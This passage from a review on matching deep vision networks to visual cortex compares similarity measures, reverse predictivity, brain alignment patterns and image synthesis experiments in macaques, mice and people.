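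A good model should therefore reach the animal-to-animal ceiling, but it can also score above it. A network might do so because it captures what monkeys have in common, or because sparse data have lowered the ceiling. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Recording from more animals and neurons can help separate them, because only the advantage due to sparse data shrinks as the data grow.

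### A pass under one measure

Feather and colleagues describe their test as a family of tests, one for each measure of similarity. Besides linear predictivity and RSA, they list soft matching, which pairs single units with single neurons, and mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, which checks only whether each image has the same close neighbours in both systems. On linear predictivity, a model could match brains as well as brains match each other and still lack the unit-by-unit tuning that animals share.

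They recommend using several measures and, for each question, the strictest suitable class of mapping. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, define such a class as the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's responses accurately onto another's. A looser mapping raises the scores of both the network and the other monkey, so it can hide differences between them.

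They also point to the freedom to choose a measure in answering another objection, based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They argue that researchers cannot simply optimise for one score if no single score defines success. They add that brain scores have levelled off or fallen over years of benchmarking instead of climbing steadily, and that regression and unfitted measures such as RSA have usually led to similar conclusions about which networks are better.

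The last of these claims is the weakest. Torres Diaz and Alvarez found that AlexNet equalled or beat Brain-Score's leading networks under unweighted RSA, and in the V1 comparison by Mendki and colleagues, the old model HMAX did about as well as modern networks. Höfling and colleagues found that standard comparisons with video fMRI made very different models look equally close to the brain. The choice of measure can also favor a model, since a researcher can report only the measure under which it passes. The 90% figure for IT comes from linear regression, one of the easiest measures on the list to score well on.

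## Which mapping can tell one layer from another

Every score in the earlier comparisons depends on a mapping, the rule that turns one system's responses into predictions of another's. A flexible mapping such as regression may fit the wrong layer almost as well as the right one. For example, Cadieu and colleagues found in 2014 that V4 sites predicted IT sites about as well as the networks did. A rigid mapping can miss real matches. If it requires every neuron to have an exact partner, it may score V4 in two monkeys as different, and it is then unlikely to identify V4's counterpart in a network. A useful mapping needs specificity, meaning that it scores the same area in two animals as alike and different areas as unlike.

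### A known network in place of the brain

Nobody knows the correct model of the ventral stream, so researchers cannot check directly whether a score identifies it. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with a target network whose design they knew. The candidate models were AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected operations to patches of the image. They sampled 3,000 units from a layer of the target network and used ridge regression to predict the units' responses from every layer of each candidate. The 3,200 images were of the kind that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT.

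One candidate always had the same design as the target but was trained from different random weights (for MLP-Mixer it was an exact copy). If the method works, this candidate should score highest, and for most target layers it did. For several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, however, a network of a different design had a higher median score. For example, CORnet-S was sometimes the best predictor of ResNet18's units. A researcher who trusted that score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

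This test was easier than a real experiment. The target's responses contained no noise, the 3,000 units far outnumbered the few hundred sites in a typical recording, and the correct design was always among the candidates. Han and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well the method can identify a design.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is closely related to RSA and fits no weights, did better. It always scored the correct design highest, though sometimes only narrowly. The lead was clearer when the comparison included every unit in the target layer.

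Even at early layers, photographs and pictures of objects separated the correct design from the others better than the textures and noise that Brain-Score had used for V1 and V2. The texture set had only 135 images, while each of the other sets had about 3,000, which may explain part of the difference.

A harder test was whether the scores could distinguish convolution from attention, the core operation of transformers. The team compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with layers of three target networks (VGG13, ResNet34 and a large transformer), leaving out any candidate with the same design as the target. The scores of the two groups overlapped at almost every layer. With regression, the difference between the groups was not significant at three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of the transformer. With CKA, it was not significant at one, seven and seven layers, respectively.

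Han and colleagues compared whole designs, using each one's highest-scoring layer, so their results do not show how often regression picks the wrong depth in a network. They do weaken any inference from a small lead in score to a feature of the brain, such as Nonaka and colleagues' conclusion, from their brain hierarchy scores, that a single feedforward path is important. AlexNet also predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, which suggests that regression scores have little room left to separate good models from better ones.

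Fitting may make models harder to tell apart because it changes their representations. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that a linear fit to VICE, a model of human similarity judgements, moved every network's arrangement of 1,854 object images closer to that of VICE. The paper links large shifts to poor accuracy in identifying which model generated the data.

### Soft matching and the case for strict measures

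One response is to forbid free mixing of units. Suppose one system has a unit for vertical edges and a unit for horizontal edges, while another has one unit that responds to the sum of those two responses and one that responds to their difference. Regression can recover the original pair from the second system's units, so it treats the two systems as equivalent. RSA has a similar limitation, because it compares distances between images, and some mixings of units, called rotations, leave those distances unchanged.

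Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, argue that the tuning of single neurons may matter and that a measure should be able to detect it. When two systems have the same number of units, their method finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation, and that average is the score. Layers and recordings rarely have the same number of units, so soft matching lets a unit divide its match among several partners. The score is the largest possible value of

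*s* = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit *i* in one system and unit *j* in the other, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight of that match. All the weights add up to 1, and every unit within a system gets the same total weight.

The equal weights prevent a large layer from looking similar to everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, and the six units of network Z copy those of X and Y. If each unit simply took its best partner, X and Y would each score 1 with Z, although they score 0 with each other. Soft matching has to use all six units of Z, so X and Y each score 0.5 with Z.

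Strict matching makes sense only if separate systems develop similar units. To test this, Khosla and Williams compared pairs of trained networks while gradually rotating the activations of one. The soft matching score fell steadily as the rotation mixed the units, in both early and late layers. Rotation also lowered the score when the two networks differed in starting weights, design or training images. Separately trained networks therefore share single-unit tuning to some degree. Khosla and Williams suggest the activation function is responsible, because it acts on each unit separately and so makes the original units different from any blend of them.

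Soft matching also distinguished between models that regression could not tell apart. Khosla and Williams compared AlexNet, ResNet-50 and two transformer networks with the fMRI responses of four people to 1,000 photographs. They tested the ventral stream, the dorsal stream and the lateral stream, a third visual pathway that responds to social scenes, among other things. Regression ranked the networks similarly in all three streams. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks fitted the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four networks fitted the ventral stream better than they fitted the other two.

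This is expected of networks trained to recognise objects, but agreement with expectations is weak evidence that a measure is right. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, reached a similar result with a different method. They broke the responses of each stream into 20 components and counted two images as alike when the same component responded most strongly to both. With this measure, networks matched the ventral stream clearly better than the other two streams, while regression and RSA gave a high match to all three.

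A practical weakness of soft matching is that it has to match every neuron, even noisy or unusual ones. A later extension by Williams, Khosla and their co-authors allows some neurons to remain unmatched.

### The inter-animal transform class

Thobani and colleagues decide how strict a mapping should be by comparing animals with each other. They use the inter-animal transform class, the strictest set of functions that still accurately maps a brain area in one animal onto the same area in another. A set is stricter than any larger set that contains it. One-to-one pairing of neurons is stricter than regression, for example, because every such pairing is also a weighted sum, but most weighted sums are not pairings.

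A set of mapping functions that is too strict leaves out some that are needed to align two animals. One person's neocortex can contain up to twice as many neurons as another's, so an exact pairing of neurons is unlikely to exist. A set that is too loose includes functions that no pair of animals needs, and these could produce a good fit to the wrong area. Once researchers have estimated the right set, they use it to predict the animal's responses from the network's and the network's from the animal's, as they would between two animals.

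Searching every possible set of functions is impractical, so the team tested a handful, first on artificial "animals". These were copies of a modified AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The modified network replaced the usual threshold with softplus, a smoother function, ln(1 + *e*ˣ), and added noise like that of real neurons. The researchers recorded the copies' responses to 10,000 photographs, fitted each mapping on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the rest.

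Ridge regression predicted the middle layers of one copy of the network from those of another only moderately well, because of the activation function. At every layer, the responses of any two copies were almost linearly related before the activation function and less so after it. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation across layers the zippering effect.

Thresholding can prevent a weighted sum of one network copy's outputs from predicting a unit in another copy. Suppose that two units in copy A receive inputs *p* and *q*, and a unit in copy B receives *p* − *q*. Before the activation function, B's unit is an exact weighted sum of A's. One image gives *p* = −1 and *q* = −3, and another gives *p* = −3 and *q* = −1. An ordinary threshold turns all four of A's values into 0, while B's unit gives 2 for the first image and 0 for the second. Because A's outputs are the same for both images,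 no weighted sum of them can predict B's unit. With softplus, A's outputs for the first image are 0.31 and 0.05, which keep enough information to recover the inputs.

The new mapping, called the Zippering Transform, does this in three steps:

1. It reverses the activation function in copy A, which recovers each unit's input from its output *y* as ln(*e*ʸ − 1).
2. It takes a fitted weighted sum of these inputs to estimate the inputs to copy B's units.
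3. It applies softplus to the estimates, which gives predictions of copy B's outputs.

The three-step mapping predicted the responses much better than ridge regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, which could learn almost any mapping, did not do much better. The three-step mapping's predictions were therefore close to the best possible, and the copies were far more alike than they had appeared under ridge regression.

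In a real neuron, the activation function converts roughly the combined input from other cells into a firing rate. Electrodes usually record only the firing rate, and the exact form of the activation function is unknown. The version for animals therefore approximates the first step by rescaling each neuron's responses towards a bell-shaped distribution, and the third with an exponential function. In the simulation, this approximation still beat ridge regression, but by less than the exact version did.

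### Scoring specificity

A mapping that predicts everything well is no use for telling areas apart. To measure specificity, Thobani and colleagues use the silhouette score, a standard statistic for judging how well groups separate. For one area in one animal it is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and *b* is the average dissimilarity to the other areas. A score near 1 means that the areas separate cleanly, and a score near 0 that they do not. The specificity of a mapping is the average over all areas and animals, or over all layers and copies in the simulation.

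The table uses invented numbers to show how the score behaves, with dissimilarity calculated as one minus the prediction score.

| Mapping | Prediction, same area | Prediction, other areas | *a* | *b* | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Intermediate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Very flexible | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Neither the strict mapping nor the flexible one is the best choice, because the strict one barely matches an area to the same area in another animal, and the flexible one fits other areas nearly as well.

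The simulated networks followed this pattern. The exact three-step mapping had the highest specificity, above ridge regression and the seven-layer network. Soft matching was less specific than ridge regression, and even gave layer 2 a higher similarity to layer 4 than to layer 3. RSA, which the team included for comparison although it doesn't predict responses, was also less specific than the three-step mapping.

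### Mice and people

The mouse data came from 31 animals that saw 118 stimuli 50 times each while probes recorded from six visual areas. The researchers predicted each animal's responses from the pooled neurons of the others. When the neurons came from the same area, soft matching again predicted least well, ridge regression did substantially better, and the approximate three-step mapping did better still. Soft matching also had lower specificity than the other two. All the scores are low because only 118 stimuli were available for fitting and testing, so the order of the methods is more informative than their values.

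For people, the team used fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven areas: V1, V2, V3, V4 and one higher area each in the ventral, lateral and parietal streams. Ridge regression was best at predicting responses in the same area of another person and had the highest specificity. Its scores also followed the visual hierarchy most closely, with distant areas less alike than neighbouring ones. The three-step mapping came close to ridge regression but did not improve on it, perhaps because a voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the activation function disappears. Soft matching had the lowest specificity. Sparse regressions, which are stricter than ridge regression because they rely on only a few voxels, also did worse than it.

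The team could not test a very flexible mapping on the human data because 1,000 photographs were too few. The result therefore shows that mappings stricter than ridge regression lose accuracy and specificity, but not whether a more flexible one would do better.

Thobani and colleagues conclude that a mapping can be good at both prediction and identification. They argue that the case for strict measures considers only half of specificity. Soft matching separates different areas, but it also separates the same area in two animals. They accept Khosla and Williams's evidence that separately trained networks develop similar single units. As a compromise for future work, they propose a three-step mapping whose weighted sums combine only restricted groups of units. They also acknowledge that different starting weights may poorly imitate the differences between real animals.

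### Why another test favoured the strict measures

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite ranking. They compared every pair of 35 networks on ImageNet photographs. The networks came from six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and transformers trained without them. A good measure should score two networks from the same family as more alike than two from different families. The statistic *d*′ is the difference between the average within-family and between-family scores, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives both *d*′ and the silhouette score.

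| Measure | What it allows | *d*′ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | No fitting | 3.79 | 0.51 |
| Soft matching | Pairing of units | 3.61 | 0.29 |
| Procrustes | Rotation of the whole population | 3.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear predictivity | Any weighted sum | 2.38 | 0.13 |

The measures differed most in how well they separated convolutional networks trained with labels from those trained without. Soft matching separated them with a *d*′ of 2.85, RSA with 2.37, and linear predictivity with 0.23.

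The two studies disagree partly because they define "the same" differently. Thobani and colleagues count two systems as the same if they are the same layer in two copies of a network, or the same area in two animals. Wu and colleagues put AlexNet in the same family as a 152-layer ResNet, and they compare only the last stage of each network before its output. Networks that recognise the same categories probably contain much the same information at that stage, arranged differently. Regression ignores the arrangement, so it cannot easily tell the families apart. This is a problem for researchers who want to know whether a network was trained with labels. Matching a layer to V4 requires a measure that can identify V4 in every monkey, and Thobani and colleagues' test is closer to that task.

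A silhouette score depends on the scale of the similarity scores as well as on which pairs are most alike. In the table of invented numbers, the strict mapping predicts the same area four times as well as other areas and the intermediate mapping only twice as well, yet the intermediate mapping has the higher silhouette score. Thobani and colleagues found that RSA's disadvantage grew when they squared its scores to make them comparable with explained variance, although squaring positive scores leaves their order unchanged.

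The practical case against strict one-to-one matching across individuals is still fairly strong, because soft matching did poorly in networks, mice and people. The case for replacing ridge regression is weaker, because the three-step mapping clearly helped in the simulation and helped in mice, but did not help in people. Thobani and colleagues did not test macaques, so we don't yet know which mapping best separates V1, V4 and IT in the macaque recordings used for most of the layer comparisons.

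### Rankings that change with the measure

The choice of measure can also change which network ranks first, as Soni and colleagues reported in 2024. Höfling and colleagues cite that work as evidence that model rankings are inconsistent across measures. According to Thobani and colleagues, Soni's group treated regression from network to brain and regression from brain to network as separate measures. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the direction of prediction.

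Höfling and colleagues' fMRI results from ten people watching short videos show how much the choice of measure can matter. Under linear predictivity, the best networks matched or exceeded the agreement between people in almost every area, so the benchmark could not measure further improvement there. RSA scores did not reach this ceiling on the same data. Both measures ranked a family of video models called V-JEPA 2 first, so changing the measure does not always change which models rank highest.

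*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) attributes such disagreements to what each measure ignores. For example, two networks can have similar distances between images but differ in the tuning of single units, so two measures can rank networks differently without either being faulty. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that many popular measures are closely related and some are essentially identical, so a network that does well on both RSA and CKA has not passed two independent tests.

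An outside standard would make it easier to choose a mapping. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes behaviour as that standard, on the grounds that differences in what two systems do should correspond to differences in their internal similarity. However, *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found that neural and behavioural scores on Brain-Score correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively.

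### Which parts of the response a network recovers

Any single score also averages over the different ways an area's response can vary from image to image. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) propose reporting which parts of that variation a model recovers. They treat an area's response to an image as a pattern across its voxels and look for the component patterns that a prediction can reproduce reliably.

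The researchers first split the repeated measurements of one person's visual area into halves and predict one half from the other by regression. They repeat this with many random splits and weight each component pattern by how consistently it recurs. They then predict the same area from another source, either that area in another person or a layer of a network. For each pattern, they calculate coverage, which is 1 if the source's predictions can fully express the pattern and 0 if they cannot express it at all.

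The result is a recovery profile, a curve of the weighted average coverage over the first pattern, the first two, the first three and so on. For example, if three patterns have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a network covers the first fully, half of the second and none of the third, the profile is 1.00, 0.89, 0.80. Another network could predict the responses equally well on average but have a different profile.

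Nakamura and colleagues applied this to responses in areas V1 to V4 from eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs. The first three patterns carried 88.6% of the weight on average, so the reliably predictable part of these responses has few dimensions. When the source was another person's brain, coverage was 0.959 for the first pattern and fell to 0.868 over the first ten, so people share the strongest patterns almost completely and the weaker ones somewhat less. A network can be compared with this whole curve, whereas the animal-to-animal ceiling is a single number.

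The networks were two ResNets, VGG-16 and a transformer, each with trained weights and with random weights. In some cases the trained and random versions predicted the responses about equally well but had different recovery profiles. A recovery profile could therefore show whether random and trained filters match V1 through the same patterns. The profile still depends on the mapping, because the researchers computed it with a form of linear regression. The data also did not include the higher areas that correspond to macaque IT.

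## Two stricter tests: predicting the network from the brain, and comparing profiles across areas

Researchers usually test a layer by predicting the neurons of one visual area from the layer's units. A layer can score well for IT on this test while containing a great deal that IT lacks, and it can score well for V4 only because it predicts every visual area well. One group tested for the first problem by reversing the regression and predicting network units from neurons. Another tested for the second by scoring each layer against 19 visual areas and checking whether the scores rose and fell from area to area as they do for a real brain area.

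### Predicting network units from IT neurons

Suppose a layer has two units, *a* and *b*, that vary independently across images, and IT has a single neuron that copies *a*. A regression from the layer predicts the neuron perfectly by putting all its weight on *a*. A regression from the neuron predicts *a* perfectly and *b* not at all, so it explains 50% of the variance on average across the two units. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026), Muzellec and Kar call the first, usual score forward predictivity and the second reverse predictivity.

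Nonaka and colleagues had already predicted network units from fMRI voxels, but left out the units that no area predicted better than chance. Muzellec and Kar focused on such units.

*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference abstract on the same project, reports recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques. The animals saw 1,320 images of ten objects, including a bear, a car and a face, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. The animals had to tell apart the two objects in each of the 45 possible pairs. Eighty people also provided recognition data. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the team also used 300 pictures of the same objects as outlines, drawings or artistic variations.

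The reverse regression swaps the two sides of the forward one, predicting each network unit from its own weighted sum of the IT sites. The team's code, released on PyPI's *Reverse Predictivity* page, runs 20 cross-validated fits by default. It also predicts one monkey's sites from the other's as a standard for comparison.

The networks that best predicted IT responses explained about 50% of their variance, but often contained units that the IT sites could not predict. This asymmetry appeared in networks as different as AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet and a vision transformer. In contrast, the two monkeys' IT responses predicted each other about equally well. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks represent images partly along dimensions that IT does not use.

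### Shared and unique units

Reverse predictivity scores each unit separately, so researchers can sort a layer into units that IT shares and units without a counterpart in the recordings, which Muzellec and Kar call common and unique units. In the conference abstract, they compared the 10% of units that IT predicted best with the 10% that it predicted worst. The best-predicted units predicted the choices of both people and macaques more accurately (*p* < 0.05), and this held across object categories. IT neurons that the other monkey's IT predicted best also predicted human behaviour better.

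The link to behaviour makes it less likely that the split is a statistical accident, but it does not show that the unique units are useless to the network. The behavioural task covered the same ten objects as the recordings, so a unit that helps to tell a bear from a zebra had an advantage on both measures. A unit tuned to teapots would barely respond to these images and would count as unique, even if a monkey also had neurons tuned to teapots.

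### What raises and lowers the reverse score

Muzellec and Kar say that reverse predictivity depends on a layer's dimensionality, the training objective, and the network's robustness to adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. According to *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, a summary of a talk on this work, larger networks and networks optimised for a single task predicted the brain better but were predicted less well from it. Networks trained on several behaviourally meaningful tasks could improve in both directions.

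In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tested the role of dimensionality by changing it during training. They chose a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. Muzellec and Kar had found an especially large gap between forward and reverse scores in networks of this kind.

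The method controls how a layer spreads its variance over its principal components. If the components are ordered from largest to smallest, the share of variance that component *i* carries falls roughly as

λᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α)

With α = 1, the tenth component carries a tenth as much variance as the first. With α = 1.5, it carries about a thirtieth. A larger α therefore means that the layer's activity has fewer effective dimensions. During training, Kostousov and colleagues estimated α for one layer near the end of the network, using components 5 to 15, and added a penalty proportional to the distance between α and a target value. They trained the networks on 80 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, without any neural data. They scored the networks on the older macaque recordings, with 168 IT sites and 3,200 images, and kept only the reliable sites.

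The IT sites explained 12% of the variance of the network's units without the penalty, and 29% in the networks with the largest α, between 1.2 and 1.6. The improvement occurred across the whole population of units but was largest among the shared ones. A combined score, the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse values, rose from about 20% to 31%.

Kostousov and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of forward predictivity as modest, but these figures suggest that it was substantial. The harmonic mean of *F* and *R* is 2*FR*/(*F* + *R*), so *F* is about 60% when *R* is 12% and the mean is 20%, and about 33% when *R* is 29% and the mean is 31%. Because of rounding, the 60% could be as low as 45%, but even then the network would have lost about a quarter of its forward score.

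We would expect this trade-off from compression. A layer whose units all copied one IT neuron would have a perfect reverse score but would predict almost nothing else in IT, so reverse scores should be read alongside forward scores. Among the fifth of units that IT predicted best, the reverse score reached 45% in the most compressed networks, above the forward score of 37%. The 45% is partly inflated because the units were chosen by their reverse scores.

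Visual cortex has an α of about 1, according to earlier recordings that Kostousov and colleagues cite. The combined score kept rising as α increased past 1, so making a layer's variance fall off as it does in cortex did not give the best match. Networks held to an α close to that of the unpenalised network had worse reverse scores than that network, and the forward loss depended more on the strength of the penalty than on α. The penalty therefore changed something besides dimensionality. The experiment covers one network design, one layer and one set of recordings, so it shows that training can narrow the gap but not how general the effect is.

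### How a good layer could fail the reverse test

The two directions differ in difficulty regardless of how well the network matches the brain. The forward direction uses thousands of noise-free units to predict each site, while the reverse uses a few hundred noisy sites to predict each unit. Weighted sums of 288 sites can produce at most 288 independent response patterns across images, so a layer that varies along more dimensions must score below 100%, even if IT as a whole contains everything in the layer.

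Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, worked out how large the effect of sampling is for centred kernel alignment (CKA), the relative of RSA that Han and colleagues tested. Their approximation gives the factor by which the standard estimate falls short of the true value. For a layer with all its units available and a brain area represented by *Q* recorded neurons, the factor is close to

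1 / √(1 + (γ − 1)/*Q*)

where γ is the effective dimensionality of the brain area. Take an area and a layer that are identical, so that the true score is 1, and record 200 neurons. If γ is 50, the estimate is about 0.90. If γ is 300, it is about 0.63. A perfect match would look worse simply because it had more dimensions. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) reports the same downward bias for CKA and for canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums in each system that correlate best with each other.

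These calculations do not apply directly to regression, but they make it plausible that high-dimensional layers have low reverse scores because the recordings are too sparse to show what IT contains.

Muzellec and Kar's comparison between monkeys is meant to answer this objection. The symmetry alone cannot do so, because two animals recorded in the same way, with similar numbers of sites, should predict each other about equally well even if both samples are poor. It is more telling to compare how well one monkey's sites predict the other monkey's sites and how well they predict network units. If they predict the sites well and the units badly, the sample is large enough to capture what IT neurons have in common, and the units differ from them. York University quotes Kar as saying that the mismatch does not arise between brains. Kar and DiCarlo found a similar pattern in eight macaques, where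 regression from one animal to another explained about 60% of the variance, against 12% for the contrastive network's units. That comparison is rough, because Kar and DiCarlo extrapolated to larger samples and Kostousov and colleagues did not.

Electrodes in similar parts of IT could still miss the same neurons in both animals, and agreement between the animals would not reveal this. Plotting the reverse score against the number of recorded sites would help to show whether some of the unique units are really shared. The same check can test agreement between animals.

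The reverse score can help choose between layers that predict an area equally well, because it favours the one with less surplus content. Thobani and colleagues found with mouse recordings that mapping in both directions can also separate whole networks better than the forward direction alone. But a shallower or narrower layer may get a higher reverse score only because it is easier to predict. The two studies of reverse predictivity used recordings from IT, so they do not show whether the reverse score would change the layer matched to V4 or V1.

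### Ten people watching short videos

Höfling and colleagues used fMRI to compare 47 networks with 19 areas of visual cortex: V1 to V4, further areas of the ventral stream, and areas involved in processing motion and space. Ten people watched three-second video clips, seeing each of 1,000 fitting clips three times and each of 102 test clips ten times. The networks included 26 ResNet-50s from the Taskonomy project, image networks trained with and without labels, and several networks trained on video. Image networks processed the clips frame by frame, and the researchers averaged each network's activations over the clip.

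To measure how well one brain matches another, the researchers predicted each person's responses from those of one other person at a time. The table shows the highest network score in each of four areas, divided by the score for these person-to-person predictions.

| Area | Linear predictivity | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.10 | 0.57 |
| V2 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| V4 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| V6 | 1.21 | 0.86 |

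Under linear predictivity, the best network equalled or exceeded the agreement between people in 13 of the 19 areas. In LO1, part of lateral occipital cortex, its score was 1.33 times that agreement. Yet no network explained more than 24% of the variance in V4. A score above 1 in the table does not mean that nothing remains to explain, because noise in the other person's fMRI data lowers the standard that a network has to beat. Höfling and colleagues also calculated a stricter reference, in which the average of nine people predicts the tenth. Averaging removes much of the noise, so this reference is considerably higher, and they think it may be a more meaningful target.

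In most areas, several networks also effectively tied for first place. To define a tie, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of ten people from the original ten, with replacement, and recalculated the leading network's average score to get a 95% confidence interval. Any network whose own average fell inside that interval counted as tied. The best-aligned networks included V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels; a convolutional version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions; and VGGT, a transformer trained to recover three-dimensional structure.

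The rule probably counts too many networks as tied. Every network scores higher in people with cleaner data, and this variation between people widens the interval even though it is unrelated to which network is better. If one network beat another by 0.01 in all ten people while scores varied by 0.05 from person to person, the two could still count as equivalent. A test on the differences within each person would be more sensitive. Still, networks with very different designs and training scored so closely that a single area's score reveals little about what makes a network resemble the brain.

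### The alignment pattern of an area

One person's V4 usually predicts another person's V4 best, neighbouring areas less well and distant areas worst. Höfling and colleagues divide each prediction score by the agreement between people for that area, and call the list of scores an alignment pattern. For V4, the list has 19 scores, one for each of the second person's areas.

A network layer also has an alignment pattern, which is its set of scores on the same 19 areas. If the layer assigned to V4 resembles V4, its scores should rise and fall across those areas as V4's do. Alignment pattern similarity is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which can come from either RSA or linear predictivity.

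The invented example below uses five areas and two layers from different networks. Each layer is the best in its network for V4, and both score 0.70 on it.

| Area in the second person | V4 of the first person | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| V2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| V3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| V4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| LO | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Layer A's scores peak at V4, much as real V4's do, and its pattern of scores across areas correlates with V4's at 0.90. Layer B fits every area fairly well but matches V1 best, and its pattern correlates with V4's at −0.19. Both layers would count as V4 matches under best-layer assignment, and the two networks would score equally well as models of V4 on the ordinary benchmark.

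A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. If all of layer A's scores were halved, its pattern similarity would still be 0.90, but it would be a much worse match for V4. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a network to be equivalent both to the network with the best score and to the network with the best pattern similarity.

### Few networks pass both parts

The researchers first checked that the patterns are stable between people by using RSA to compare each person's patterns with the average pattern of the others. The similarity was 0.91 for V1 and around 0.8 for most areas. They also compared the patterns with maps of the brain's wiring, made from diffusion scans of 1,065 people. The two agreed better than chance in six areas, most closely in V1 (0.82) and V2 (0.80).

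No network matched the human patterns as closely as people's patterns match one another. The networks with the highest scores on an area often did not have the most brain-like patterns. V-JEPA 2, which led the ordinary ranking, had low pattern similarity in most areas. Under linear predictivity, it fitted V1 and higher areas about equally well, as layer B does in the example. Requiring both a high score and a brain-like pattern left far fewer candidates for most areas and ruled out the V-JEPA networks in most areas. Höfling and colleagues therefore distinguish tools for predicting brain responses from computational models of the brain.

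The alignment pattern evaluates one layer, whereas the brain hierarchy score describes the order of a whole network. The pattern can show that a layer's assignment to an area rests on general-purpose features, but it does not by itself identify a better layer. The researchers chose each layer by its score on the target area and examined its pattern afterwards, so another layer in the same network might have a slightly lower score and a much better pattern.

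The test is least reliable for V4. The similarity of its pattern between people was only 0.68, the lowest of the 19 areas along with V8, and fell to 0.57 under linear predictivity. Its pattern was also unrelated to the wiring data (0.06). One possible reason is that the area borders came from a standard atlas. A border that is slightly wrong in one person would mix some V3 voxels into V4, making the V4 pattern look more like V3's. A layer that matched only V4 would then score lower because it lacked this resemblance.

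Feedback could produce a similar error, because fMRI is too slow to separate V4's first response from signals that return from higher areas, and a feedforward network has no such signals. Dividing by the agreement between people is also risky in areas where people agree only weakly, because it turns a small change in a network's raw score into a large change in its pattern. Höfling and colleagues doubt whether the extra differences that appear after this division are meaningful when so much variance remains unexplained. Failing to match V4's pattern is therefore weaker evidence against a layer than failing to match V1's.

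## Experiments that change the images

Linear predictivity, RSA, reverse predictivity and alignment patterns all compare responses to a fixed set of pictures. In any such set, the properties of the pictures vary together. Faces, for example, share a shape, a colour and a texture. A layer and a brain area can therefore have correlated responses even if they respond to different properties. To separate the properties, researchers have to make pictures in which they vary independently.

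### Driving V4 sites with synthesised images

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a match between a network and V4 to control neurons. They recorded from V4 in three macaques. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, describes 640 greyscale images showing objects on natural backgrounds, made from 64 objects of the same kind as in the 2014 study. The monkeys saw each image at least 31 times. The team modelled the responses at each recording site using AlexNet's internal activations, much as in linear predictivity.

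The team then kept the network and the weights fixed and changed the image. A site's predicted firing rate varies smoothly with the pixels, so a computer can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the prediction. The team started from a random image, moved every pixel a little in the direction that raised the prediction, and repeated this many times. This produced an abstract pattern that, according to the model, should make the site fire very strongly. They showed these patterns to the monkeys.

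For most sites, the patterns pushed the firing rate above the highest rate produced by the object images, typically by about 40%. The team also tried the harder task of raising one site's firing rate while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. They partly succeeded, even among sites with overlapping receptive fields. Patterns made with a model that captured only the position of each site's receptive field would have raised the firing rates of these overlapping sites together.

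This result is the clearest evidence that a layer match is useful in practice. The team fitted the model to pictures of objects, but its predictions also held for patterns unlike any of them, at firing rates outside the range used for fitting.

The gain may be overstated, because the comparison images showed only 64 objects and other natural pictures might have driven the sites harder. Finding a strong stimulus also doesn't require a matched layer. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes experiments in V1, V4 and posterior IT in which an image-generating network proposed pictures and the neuron's firing rate guided the search. Bashivan and colleagues had no such feedback while they made their images, so their model had to predict the responses accurately beforehand. But neighbouring layers hold much the same information, and another layer of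 AlexNet might have done as well.

### What a layer cannot tell apart

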